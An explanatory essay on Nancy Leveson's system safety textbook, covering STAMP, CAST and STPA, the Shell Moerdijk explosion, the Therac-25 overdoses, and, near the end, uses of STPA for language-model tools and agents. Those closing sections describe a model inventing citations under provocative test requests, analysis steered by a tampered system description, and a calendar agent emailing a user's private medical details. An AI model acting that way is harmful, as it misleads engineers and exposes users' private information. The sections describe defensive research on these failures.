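# Nancy Leveson's An Introduction to System Safety Engineering and Its Use in AI Safety

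## The book and its explanation of why accidents happen

*An Introduction to System Safety Engineering* (2023) is a textbook by Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). System safety is the engineering discipline of identifying hazards in a whole system, including its operators and managers, and designing and managing the system to prevent them. In an MIT News interview, Leveson traced the discipline to the aerospace engineers who built American intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. She came to it from computer science, and much of her research has been on software that people's lives depend on, such as the system that keeps airliners from colliding. AI safety researchers have borrowed her methods, especially a hazard analysis method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis).

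The book has fourteen chapters. The early ones cover the field's history, risk, definitions, and the roles of software and people in accidents. The later ones cover accident models, accident investigation, hazard analysis, design, human factors, certification and the management of safety. Four appendices, which take up more than a quarter of the pages, describe major accidents in medicine, spaceflight, petrochemicals and nuclear power, from the Therac-25 radiation machine to Fukushima.

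Much of this comes from two of Leveson's earlier books. She starts from the framing and lessons of *Safeware* (1995), her text on computers and safety, and adds the systems theory from *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Her students at MIT were already reading the two together in 2016, when the reading list on MIT OpenCourseWare paired chapters from both.

### Safety is not reliability

Leveson gives a few ordinary words strict definitions. A loss is any outcome that the people responsible for a system regard as unacceptable, such as deaths, wrecked equipment, a failed mission or a damaged reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its surroundings. A runaway chemical reaction is therefore a hazard even when nobody is near the reactor. A safety constraint is a rule the system must follow to stay out of a hazard, for example that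 reactor pressure must never exceed a certain level.

A controller, which could be a program, a pilot, a plant manager or a government agency, issues commands to keep a process within its safety constraints. The controller receives information about the process, called feedback, and uses it to build a process model, which is its estimate of the state the process is in. In a person this is a mental model, and in software it may be just a few stored variables.

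None of these definitions mentions parts breaking. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and in *Safety-III* Leveson considers equating reliability with safety the most important confusion in this area. In her example, a gun fired in an empty desert, pointed away from the shooter, is both reliable and safe, while the same gun fired in a crowded mall is just as reliable but not safe.

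The difference matters most with software, which does not wear out or stop at random. Leveson attributes most software-related losses to errors in the requirements in her 2026 journal article *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*. The program does what its developers intended, but they had a wrong or incomplete understanding of the system it would run in.

Redundancy, the classic way to increase reliability, does not protect against an error that every redundant channel shares. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an aircraft has two control channels that fail independently, each once in 1,000 flights. Both will fail on the same flight once in a million flights. Now suppose that both channels run software with the same missing requirement, and that the condition it should have covered arises once in 10,000 flights. Each time it arises, both channels do the wrong thing together, so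 the aircraft loses both a hundred times as often as it would from independent failures alone. Better hardware barely helps. If each channel failed only once in 10,000 flights, independent double failures would drop to once in a hundred million flights, but the shared error would still occur once in 10,000.

### From chains of failures to control

The traditional explanation of an accident is a chain of failures, each leading directly to the next. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* gives a simple example in which water gets into a tank and corrodes the metal, and the weakened tank explodes at a certain pressure. Engineers who think this way try to break the chain by making parts stronger, duplicating them, putting barriers between events, and giving operators detailed procedures.

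Leveson accepts that some accidents happen like this, but she objects to what the chain omits. It has no natural place for a wrong requirement, for two devices that each work correctly but interfere with each other, or for a manager who puts off maintenance to save money. An investigator who works backwards along a chain also has to stop somewhere, often at the operator. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen suggested that this is because it is hard to keep tracing causes back through a person. The organisation then fixes the symptom but leaves underlying causes that can lead to another accident.

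Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory which holds that losses come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. It treats chains of failures as a special case. STAMP is based on the idea of emergence, which means that safety arises from the way parts interact and can't be established by inspecting each part separately. For example, a valve may be dangerous only in combination with the rest of a particular plant.

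The basic unit of STAMP is a feedback loop. A controller issues a command, an actuator (a valve motor, say) carries it out, sensors send back measurements, and the controller updates its process model before it decides again. This can go wrong in four ways:

- The decision rule is flawed, so that the controller picks a bad command even when its beliefs are true.
- The process model is false. An operator thinks that someone has added catalyst to a reactor, and nobody has.
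- The feedback is wrong, missing or late, which is a common way for a process model to become false.
- The command does not take effect, because the actuator or the process itself breaks down or has a design flaw.

This explanation still includes broken components, mostly sensors and actuators, but the first two faults can occur even when every component works.

Control loops combine into a control structure, a model of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. In a factory, software controls the valves, operators supervise the software, managers direct the operators through procedures, training and staffing, and a regulator oversees the company. Leveson draws one such hierarchy for the people who develop a system and another for those who run it, with links between them. She counts policies, shared values and workplace culture as forms of control. The same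 faults occur at the higher levels. For example, Leveson describes industries in which agencies rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Staff then reported fewer incidents, and serious accidents increased.

She also sorts causes into three levels. The lowest is what happened, such as an explosion. The middle level is how it happened and who was involved, such as a badly designed valve or an operator who did not notice a reading. The highest is why the organisation allowed those conditions to exist, and she lists complacency, production pressure, poor learning from incidents and careless handling of change. The events are usually specific to one accident, but the systemic causes recur across a company or an industry, so removing them prevents the most losses.

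How much STAMP differs from earlier accident models is disputed. Leveson has described the psychologist James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up, as a reinvention of an old theory of falling dominoes. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that a falling domino is enough to topple the next one, while a breached barrier is necessary for an accident but not sufficient, because the next barrier will normally hold. Reason also traced the holes to decisions in the organisation, some made years earlier. Hopkins sees nothing wrong with Leveson's approach and finds it very similar to Reason's. He seems to be right about Reason, but STAMP adds the loop, which gives investigators two specific things to look for behind each hole, a mistaken belief and the feedback that should have corrected it.

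### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is the STAMP method for investigating accidents. It does not assign blame, which Leveson leaves to the courts. The investigator identifies the hazards and safety constraints, draws the control structure at the time of the accident, and works upwards from the physical process. For each controller, the investigator establishes its responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, what it believed, and which circumstances made that behaviour seem sensible.

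One of her fullest worked examples is the explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014. She wrote the analysis for a European Union exercise comparing methods of accident analysis, and based it on the Dutch Safety Board's report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015).

Shell had replaced the catalyst, a bed of pellets, in one unit of the plant, and a crew was restarting it. They ran liquid ethylbenzene and nitrogen gas over the pellets while gradually raising the temperature. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which everyone involved had believed it would not do. The nitrogen flow was 240 kilograms an hour, while the design flow was 475 and Shell later calculated that about 1,700 was necessary. Because the flow was too low, the liquid spread unevenly and left some pellets dry. Nothing carried the heat away from the dry zones, so hot spots formed.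 Further reactions gave off gas, and the pressure began to climb.

Liquid then rose too high in a neighbouring vessel. Because liquid is dangerous in the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, an automatic device closed the line to it. The device worked as designed, but closing the line also trapped the gas. The pressure rose from 7 bar to at least 93 within about two minutes, too fast for the pressure relief devices to control. The reactor exploded, and the neighbouring vessel exploded 20 seconds later. The blast injured two workers and threw debris as far as 800 metres.

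Leveson concludes that none of the physical controls failed until the reactor and the vessel themselves gave way. This is slightly uncertain because the control system reset automatically after the first of two high-level alarms that evening but not after the second, so the flare line stayed closed. The Safety Board could not find out why the second reset did not happen, and Leveson thought the software should be examined closely.

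Further up the control structure, the feedback was poor. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to reveal hot spots. Shell had configured the automation for normal production, so the operators had to manage the restart largely by hand. Their screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising.

The two people in charge knew the unit well in normal operation, but neither had restarted it after a catalyst change, which happens once every three or four years. According to the design data, they should have heated the unit by 30°C an hour, but they had agreed with a process engineer on 50°C. They thought it was warming too slowly and added heat. Fluctuating pressures and frequent alarms did not worry them, because earlier restarts had gone the same way. The alarm for high reactor temperature sounded 23 seconds before the explosion.

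They did not know about the lower figure because it was no longer in the work instructions. Operators had written these themselves because they could not follow the designers' manual. They started from the 2011 version, which was based on one from 2007. The heating rate and the nitrogen flow had been removed as inessential during these revisions. Shell's design division approved the resulting instructions.

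The belief about ethylbenzene was even older. The Dutch engineers' society KIVI traces it to a 1977 test at 130°C with the catalyst then in use. Shell later changed catalysts, and in 2011 the supplier changed its production process, which left much more of a reactive chromium compound in the pellets. The supplier's safety sheet included this information but did not highlight it. In its 2014 risk screening, Shell assumed that nothing had changed, and nobody ran a laboratory test. Shell had earlier warnings from runaway reactions at Moerdijk in 1999 and at a sister plant in Nanhai, China, in 2010, but it blamed the second on a hydrogen leak and did not revisit the assumption. Meanwhile, managers judged process safety mainly by the number of leaks, which was falling.

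Government inspectors, short of time and staff, mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper and did some spot checks on their use. Moerdijk scored among the best sites they supervised. Aerossurance's *Moerdijk Explosion* (2015) notes with some surprise that even after the explosion, the Safety Board took a positive view of the site's safety management system, although Shell had not followed its own rules for managing change. But DutchNews.nl's *Shell fined €2.5m over blast and leak at Moerdijk plant* (2019) reports that a Dutch court penalized Shell for the explosion and a later chemical leak.

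The same false process model, that the restart was a low-risk step, was present at every level from the control panel up to the inspectorate, and no feedback corrected it. STAMP is good at revealing this kind of pattern. The case is a limited test of CAST, though. Leveson had to assume parts of Shell's control structure, and a large share of her entries are questions she could not ask anyone, such as who decided that a restart needed no automated help. Most of the causes were already in the Safety Board's report, which she praises for going well beyond a list of failures.

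### The dispute with Safety-II

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about where investigators should look. In *Resilience Engineering*, Hollnagel (2016) observes that the word "safety" makes most people think of things going wrong. He calls the resulting approach Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong. His alternative, Safety-II, aims for as many things as possible to go right. People constantly adjust their work to conditions that no designer foresaw, and in his view those adjustments explain both ordinary success and the occasional accident. He therefore argues that investigators should study everyday work and that managers should treat people as a source of flexibility.

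This dispute is partly between former allies. Leveson had edited an early book on resilience engineering, the school behind Safety-II, with Hollnagel and David Woods. *The bad apple theory won't work* (Dekker and Leveson, 2014) is a letter she wrote with Dekker, another well-known critic of traditional safety thinking, against the idea that a few bad individuals cause accidents.

Leveson began her attack on Safety-II in *Safety III* (2020), where she argued that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. They have always put prevention first. Hospitals, for example, sterilise their instruments before anyone gets an infection. She has a point, but she overstates it when she treats Safety-I as purely reactive, because in Hollnagel's own summary table, Safety-I also includes responding to anything that people classify as an unacceptable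 risk.

Her other criticisms are stronger. Leveson finds "going right" too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while poisoning its surroundings, so increasing what goes right does not necessarily reduce what goes wrong. She also thinks success is a poor guide to what is safe. A worker who skips a step a hundred times without harm learns that skipping it is safe, and usually finds the limit of safe behavior only by crossing it. Hollnagel counts on people to notice trouble and step in, but she replies that they can do so only if the designers have given them accurate information in time to act on it.

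Sympathisers of resilience engineering answer that the design is never complete. The blog Surfing Complexity presents their argument that operators always have to fill the gaps designers leave. This usually makes the system safer, but investigators tend to notice it only when it contributed to an accident. The blog considers both camps right in their milder forms, since relying on human adaptation is dangerous but unavoidable. A Danish article, Patientsikkerhed's *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, is more appreciative. It describes Leveson's 2020 paper as thorough and calls it a prequel because she draws on safety models and methods from the Second World War to shape future thinking about safety.

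The main disagreement is probably about prediction. A reader of Surfing Complexity quotes an unpublished paper in which Leveson says of engineered systems that "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior." Resilience engineers doubt this, and the Moerdijk accident partly supports each side. The operators adapted by adding heat and setting the nitrogen flow at their own discretion, but they lacked the right information and made things worse. Shell's designers and analysts, however, had relied for decades on the result of the 1977 test and did not notice when changes to the catalyst made it out of date. Studying how ordinary restarts went, as Hollnagel recommends, would at least have shown that crews routinely worked through alarms.

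## How to carry out an STPA hazard analysis

Engineers use STPA to look for the same kinds of flaws in a control structure that investigators look for with CAST, but before an accident rather than after one. They can start while the system is still a rough concept. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Thomas is Leveson's colleague at MIT and has also co-written several of the main studies that evaluate the method.

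The handbook's main example is the wheel brakes of an airliner. A brake computer pulses the brakes in a skid. It also contains an autobrake, which applies the brakes after landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff. The crew can arm the autobrake, switch the computer off or brake manually.

### Step 1: Define losses, hazards and constraints

The people with a stake in the system first choose the losses they want to prevent. For an aircraft, these include death or injury and damage to the aircraft. Engineers then list the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as the aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. They can split a broad hazard into narrower ones by asking what must be controlled to prevent it. On the ground, that means deceleration, acceleration and steering, so one narrower hazard is that the aircraft does not slow down enough after landing. Inverting this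 hazard gives the safety constraint that the aircraft must start slowing within a specified number of seconds of landing and slow at no less than a specified rate, though engineers can set the numbers later.

The team also has to decide what to count as part of the system. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city, but they can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

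A common mistake is to write "brake failure" as a hazard. Brake failure is only one possible cause, and naming it this early narrows the search, because an aircraft with working brakes can also fail to slow down. "The aircraft is in an unsafe state" is too vague to be useful. Some beginners list normal conditions, such as being in flight, as hazards, or write a constraint that already prescribes a particular device. The handbook suggests keeping to about seven to ten hazards at this level.

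### Step 2: Draw the control structure

The first diagram needs only a few boxes, with the crew at the top, the brake computer in the middle and the brakes at the bottom. The team assigns each controller its responsibilities, then works out which commands and information it needs and which feedback would provide that information. The autobrake has to brake after landing, so it needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, which switches that detect weight on the wheels can provide. The crew has to switch off a faulty brake computer, so they need a fault indication.

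Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to reveal a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same device with no way to resolve the conflict.

Deciding who controls whom can be hard. Air traffic control has authority over pilots, even though pilots may disobey an instruction when safety requires it. When pilots declare an emergency, air traffic control has to respond, but the declaration still counts as feedback because the pilots do not manage the airspace. Leveson and Thomas say that such mistakes rarely affect the results much. If the team draws a command as feedback, it will examine the same problem in step 4 instead of step 3. Treating the diagram as a map of physical connections, or assuming that an arrow means a command will be obeyed, is a worse mistake.

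### Step 3: Find the unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that creates a hazard in a particular context. The team takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the autobrake's command to brake, the handbook's examples amount to the following:

- Not given: the autobrake does not command braking during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it.
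- Given when it should not be: the autobrake commands braking during a normal takeoff.
- Given at the wrong time: the autobrake waits too many seconds after touchdown before it commands braking.
- Wrong duration: the autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

Each entry becomes a constraint on the controller. For instance, the autobrake must not command braking during a normal takeoff, because the aircraft might not reach flying speed.

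The context is essential because braking is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. Beginners often write the outcome ("resulting in a collision") or a false belief ("when it wrongly thinks the aircraft is landing") instead of the context. The belief is a cause, which belongs in step 4. Teams also tend to cross out an entry because a safeguard exists, such as the crew's ability to brake by hand if the autobrake does nothing. But STPA is a worst-case method, and the safeguard may not work either.

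Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete. Even if that is true, an analyst may not think of every dangerous context. They also recommend checking the amount and direction of a command, because braking too weakly or unevenly can be dangerous.

Analysts examine people's commands in the same way. For example, the crew might switch off the brake computer when the aircraft needs its anti-skid function. Automation does not necessarily reduce the number of unsafe control actions. MIT PSAS, the MIT partnership that promotes these methods, summarises a 2016 study in which Thomas and Megan France analysed four designs for automated parking. More automation reduced the impact of some of the drivers' unsafe control actions but introduced new kinds, and the highly automated designs had 50% more unsafe control actions to prevent in total.

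### Step 4: Find the loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe command could fail to take effect. The handbook gives several scenarios in which an armed autobrake does not brake after landing. In the simplest, its hardware fails. Two others start with an error in the brake computer's model of the situation. The handbook leaves the reader to write the resulting requirements, so the ones here are illustrations.

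In one of these two scenarios, the wheel speed signal briefly drops to zero while the anti-skid function is working. The brake computer then treats the aircraft as stopped and does not brake, although every part is working as designed. A suitable requirement is that the computer must not treat a momentary zero as a stop and must check the reading against an independent measurement of the aircraft's motion.

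In the other, the computer receives no sign of touchdown and treats the aircraft as still flying. The wheels may be skimming over water and turning too slowly, a crosswind landing may produce conflicting signals, or a sensor may have failed. The computer should therefore be required to detect a landing within a set time on a wet runway and in a crosswind, even with one sensor broken. It should also be required to warn the crew when its signals conflict, so that they can brake by hand.

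Similar problems have caused accidents with thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft by redirecting engine thrust. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 accident in Moscow, where a Tupolev landed softly in a crosswind. The switches on its wheels did not register the landing, so the reversers did not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work and applied high engine power, which accelerated the aircraft into a highway embankment.

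Making the detection more sensitive could cause the opposite error. On the Mars Polar Lander, the landing legs generated false signals as they unfolded. The software treated these as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A new requirement therefore has to go back through the analysis.

The handbook also covers correct commands that have no effect. For example, the autobrake may command braking after an earlier command has switched the brakes to a mode that bypasses the autobrake. To include security, the team asks whether an attacker could cause each scenario, such as by faking the wheel speed.

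The most common mistake in this step is to list single causes, such as "wheel speed sensor failure", without explaining how they combine with other conditions to produce a hazard. In the finished analysis, each scenario links back to an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss, so engineers can see which parts to redo when the design changes.

### How STPA compares with older methods

Engineers already had several ways to look for hazards. In fault tree analysis, they start from an unwanted event and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they ask what would happen if each component failed. In a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), a team looks for ways a plant could deviate from its intended operation. According to the process safety firm Primatech, the team divides the plant into parts such as pipes and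 vessels, applies words like "no", "more" and "less" to the intended flow or temperature, and brainstorms the causes and consequences of each deviation.

| Method | Input | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | An unwanted event and a fairly detailed design | Combinations of failures, with a probability where failure rates exist | Wrong requirements, and accidents in which nothing fails |
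| FMEA | A list of components and the ways they fail | The effects of each failure | Combinations of failures, and unsafe interactions between working parts |
| HAZOP | A plant design and its intended operating conditions | Deviations, their causes and their consequences | Many flaws in the intended design itself, especially in automation |
| STPA | A control structure, which can be rough at first | Unsafe behaviour by people, software and organisations, with or without a failure | Most effects of physical layout, such as how a fire spreads, and probabilities |

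In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and Thomas say that in all the evaluations STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at much lower cost. Leveson is more cautious in her 2026 article when comparing STPA with HAZOP. She says there have been very few scientific comparisons of the two, and that the published ones often use simple systems and inexperienced STPA teams.

### The fertilizer plant study

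The comparison Leveson considers the most scientific is a 2022 study by Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas. It examined a fertilizer plant's carbon dioxide removal system, which had both automatic and human controls.

A HAZOP team had analysed the system before it went into operation. The team included many experts on the design and facilitators with decades of experience, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, most of them about interlocks, alarms, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". But it missed a requirement to cut off the seal gas supply valve when a unit called the methanator automatically shuts down. That omission contributed to a hydrogen fire once the plant was running.

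An STPA team later analysed the same system without knowing about the fire. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time and knew the system less well. It could ask specific questions that came up during the analysis, but the answers could use only material from before the plant began operating. The team identified the causes of the incident and the corrective actions that the plant had discovered only afterwards.

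Both methods found physical problems such as blocked valves. According to Leveson, the HAZOP did not adequately consider missing or unsafe logic in the automation, missing feedback, or operators' mistaken assumptions about what the automation would do. It also gave too little attention to conflicts between controllers, such as an automatic trip just as an operator commands a valve to open.

This is good evidence that STPA can find a serious flaw that a competent HAZOP missed, but weaker evidence that STPA is better in general, because the study covered only one plant and one of its authors co-wrote the STPA handbook. The researchers also ran STPA on a system in which HAZOP had already missed the cause of a fire, so HAZOP could not have done better than STPA on that flaw. Leveson does not say how many recommendations the STPA team made, or whether the HAZOP found anything that STPA missed.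 A fairer test would use several plants, chosen before anyone knew what was wrong with them.

### The aviation authorities' evaluation

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a broader trial. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports the views of about 20 FAA specialists and of experts from the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, the UN's aviation agency ICAO, and NASA. The participants learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety assessments. They then compared their results with problems that had been found in operation.

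They found real flaws in design, requirements and human interactions that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. All respondents said STPA was better at identifying critical assumptions about people and automation. Most believed it would have caught the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice. They recommended making STPA part of safety assessment and running pilot projects.

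These are the opinions of people who had just taken part in STPA workshops, not the agencies' official positions. Some participants answered the 737 MAX question without having attended the whole discussion of the accidents. The participants did not apply STPA to a full certification project.

The evaluation also identified practical obstacles. An STPA team needs a qualified facilitator, usually someone with years of experience leading large projects. The FAA had too few staff with that experience. It also lacked guidance for companies that wanted to submit an STPA analysis and specific enough criteria for reviewing one. Companies have little incentive to show regulators the extra hazards they find, because this can lengthen certification.

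The report's most persuasive case concerns an aircraft engine control system. After the usual safety assessment and two years of flight tests, analysts applied STPA and found a potentially catastrophic failure scenario and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. Regulators had meanwhile approved systems with the same intended functions on other aircraft without STPA. Those systems later caused two unexpected shutdowns of both engines, in the way the analysis had predicted. Because the analysis came before the shutdowns, this is stronger evidence than the fertilizer study, though the account again depends largely on Thomas's own work.

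### Analyst variability and missing probabilities

One objection to STPA is that its results depend on who does the analysis. This problem is older than STPA. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the early 1960s partly because the quality of its earlier reviews depended too heavily on who was in the team.

Leveson replies that STPA teams in published comparisons are often new to the method and do not perform it well. Thomas and Van Houdt add that people with standard STPA training consistently found the flaws in the engine control system, but they give no figures. Leveson's explanation is plausible, but it could be used to excuse almost any poor result. She does accept that researchers still need to study the performance of trained analysts. Even if training solves the problem, the need for an experienced facilitator is a drawback.

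STPA also gives no probabilities, which many industries use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Leveson and Thomas quote an aviation standard that gives the example of requiring an aircraft to lose all wheel braking less than once in two million flights. They think such a target made sense when brakes were almost entirely hardware with known failure rates, but that nobody can show that a braking system full of software meets it. Early in a project there is no detailed design to calculate from, and records of older systems are little help if the new one is very different. People are also bad at estimating the likelihood of rare events. Leveson and Thomas say that real projects have often dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even though there was a realistic way for them to happen.

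Leveson's alternative is to judge risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints. Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo developed this idea in a 2021 MIT thesis, which MIT PSAS summarises. They replaced the likelihood estimates in a conventional risk matrix with ratings of how well the mitigations work, and tried the result on a military-style design problem for a future rotary-wing aircraft programme.

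Leveson is right that nobody has a meaningful failure rate for a requirement that the designers forgot. But a team with hundreds of scenarios and a limited budget still has to choose among them, and rating a mitigation also takes judgement. Where good failure data exist, as for many valves and sensors, a fault tree provides information that STPA does not, so using both seems sensible. In the report of a 2021 trial, which Thomas also co-wrote, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly called STPA a suitable complement to their existing work.

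### Using language models to do the analysis

STPA involves a lot of tedious enumeration, which makes it an obvious task for language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a type. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, that controller gets no entries.

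The choice of model made a large difference. The researchers tried five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183, though both models are now old. Repeated runs of the same model mostly gave similar numbers, so models differ from one another, as human analysts do. The counts don't measure how much of each model's output was correct.

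Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to this kind of tool. They treated the language model, the automatic checks and the engineer as controllers, and identified several hazards. The model can cite safety standards that do not exist or write constraints too vague to test. The tool may keep no record of which prompt produced which result, and someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis.

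The researchers turned these findings into safeguards, including 21 principles that they put in the model's instructions. They then gave the tool 20 requests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, such as inventing citations. On a scale from 0 to 2, the principles raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect.

Another of their measures worked less well. They searched the tool's analysis of itself for words associated with eight further safeguards, such as keeping an audit log. In one comparison, they found six of the eight when the tool's instructions included no principles, and only three when the instructions included the full set. Matching words can show that an analysis mentions a problem, but not that the analysis deals with the problem properly.

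The finished tool will not produce a PDF or email a report until the analysis passes its automatic checks or an engineer gives a written reason for overriding them. The checks can catch a vague constraint or an unverified standard, but someone who knows the system still has to review the control structure because the checks can't verify that it matches the real system.

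## Designing for safety and judging whether a system is safe

A hazard analysis only helps if engineers use it to change the design. In safety-guided design, they analyse hazards as they make design decisions, starting with the earliest ones. They analyse a rough concept, turn the hazards they find into safety constraints, and choose a design that satisfies those constraints. Then they analyse that design too, because every part they add can create new hazards.

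In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson uses the example of a mobile robot that services the heat-resistant tiles on the belly of the Space Shuttle. One hazard is that the robot tips over when it extends its arm. A very heavy base would prevent this, but it would do more damage in a collision, and workers could not easily push it aside in an emergency. A very wide base would not fit through a crowded hangar. Legs that fold out to steady the robot avoid these problems but create a new hazard, because the arm could be out while the legs are folded. So the engineers add two constraints: the arm must not move until the legs are out, and the legs must not fold until the arm is stowed. They then look for ways the robot's controls could violate either constraint.

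All of this is cheap while the robot is still a design on paper. Leveson points out that in a finished system with millions of lines of software, a change is very likely to introduce other problems. Changing the requirements late is so expensive that it can end a project. People then face heavy pressure not to find anything serious, which turns the final safety check into a formality.

Two projects that MIT PSAS summarises show how early the analysis can begin. Justin Poh, Leveson and Natasha Neogi used STPA to compare two ways of managing air taxi traffic before there was enough detail for the usual simulations. Wataru Suzuki analysed a plan to automate part of the driving on Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen. He found, for example, that a train could depart with an undetected passenger caught between its doors and the platform doors, even if no component had failed. Neither system was in service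 at the time, so the projects show that early analysis is feasible but not how many accidents it prevents.

### Which measures to prefer

System safety engineers rank the possible responses to a hazard. The examples here apply the ranking to the runaway reaction at Moerdijk and are only illustrations:

1. Eliminate the hazard, by warming the reactor with a liquid that cannot react with the catalyst.
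2. Make it less likely, with automation that refuses to add heat when the nitrogen flow is too low.
3. Control it once it occurs, with a vent that stays open and is large enough for the gas.
4. Limit the damage, by keeping people away from the unit during a restart.

Measures further down the list generally depend on more things going right. Someone or something has to detect the problem, respond in time and have equipment that works. At Moerdijk, three containment valves failed to work by remote control, and the fire was too intense for anyone to operate them by hand straight away.

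Engineers cannot always eliminate a hazard, and what they do instead can create new hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of fire in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). Engineers first try to remove the fuel and the sources of ignition. If they have to install a fire suppression system instead, they must also analyse what happens when that system fails. Bloomfield and Rushby advise keeping such protective parts small, simple and separate from everything else.

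### The Therac-25 overdoses

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) did the reverse with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so Leveson's account in the appendix *Medical Devices* relies on public documents and includes only partial information about how AECL developed the software.

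The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. The main hazard was the strong beam firing with no target in the way. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. AECL left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of which it had reused from an even older machine.

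AECL carried out a safety analysis in 1983 using a fault tree, but excluded programming errors because it believed testing had already reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion and gave no justification for the number.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to electrons. If an operator finished such a correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the screen showed the new setting but part of the software kept the old one. The strong beam fired with no target in place. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which gave no useful information. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient received a second overdose and died five months later.

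The Therac-20's software contained the same error. When users triggered it there, the hardware protection blew a fuse and nobody was hurt.

AECL responded by telling hospitals not to use the cursor key for corrections. The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from an unrelated error. A one-byte variable returned to zero every 256th time the software increased it, which made the software skip its check of the turntable. Brown University's lecture slides, *Safety-critical systems*, list the missing hardware cross-check and the assumption that fixing one bug had made the machine safe among AECL's mistakes.

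An analysis of the whole machine would have started with the hazard and identified unsafe control actions, such as the software turning on the strong beam while the target is out of position. The analysts would then have asked how the software could be wrong about the turntable's position, and what would stop the beam if it was. AECL already knew about this hazard, since its earlier machine had protection against it, so identifying it did not require hindsight. An independent interlock would have guarded against both programming errors even if nobody had found them. AECL added hardware protection only after the sixth overdose.

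### Enforceable rules for AI agents

A language model that can send email or edit files raises a similar problem. Its developers can train it to behave well, but they cannot list every mistake it might make. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to find the hazards and then enforcing rules from outside the model.

One example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. It has tools to list events, change an event and send an email. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease conflicts with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent tells the user's colleagues why. Every tool works correctly, and there is no attacker.

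Doshi and colleagues start with the people affected, ask what each values, and turn those values into losses. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information, and the hazardous behaviour is including that information in an email. The other people at the meeting value timely news, so another loss is finding out late that it has moved. The resulting requirements are that emails must contain only the essential details of an event unless the user authorises more, and that the agent must promptly notify everyone when it changes an event.

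A model might interpret such sentences in different ways, so the researchers rewrite them as rules that ordinary software can check. Under the first rule, only people attending an event may see its details. Anything the agent derives from those details is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient may not see. The second rule requires the agent to send each attendee one email directly after every change to an event. Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and block it, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user to confirm it. It would ask only when there was a real risk of loss, because people who get constant requests stop reading them.

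To apply the privacy rule, the software must be able to identify private data. Doshi and colleagues want to extend the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, so that tools must label their data as public or private and trusted or untrusted, and declare what they can do.

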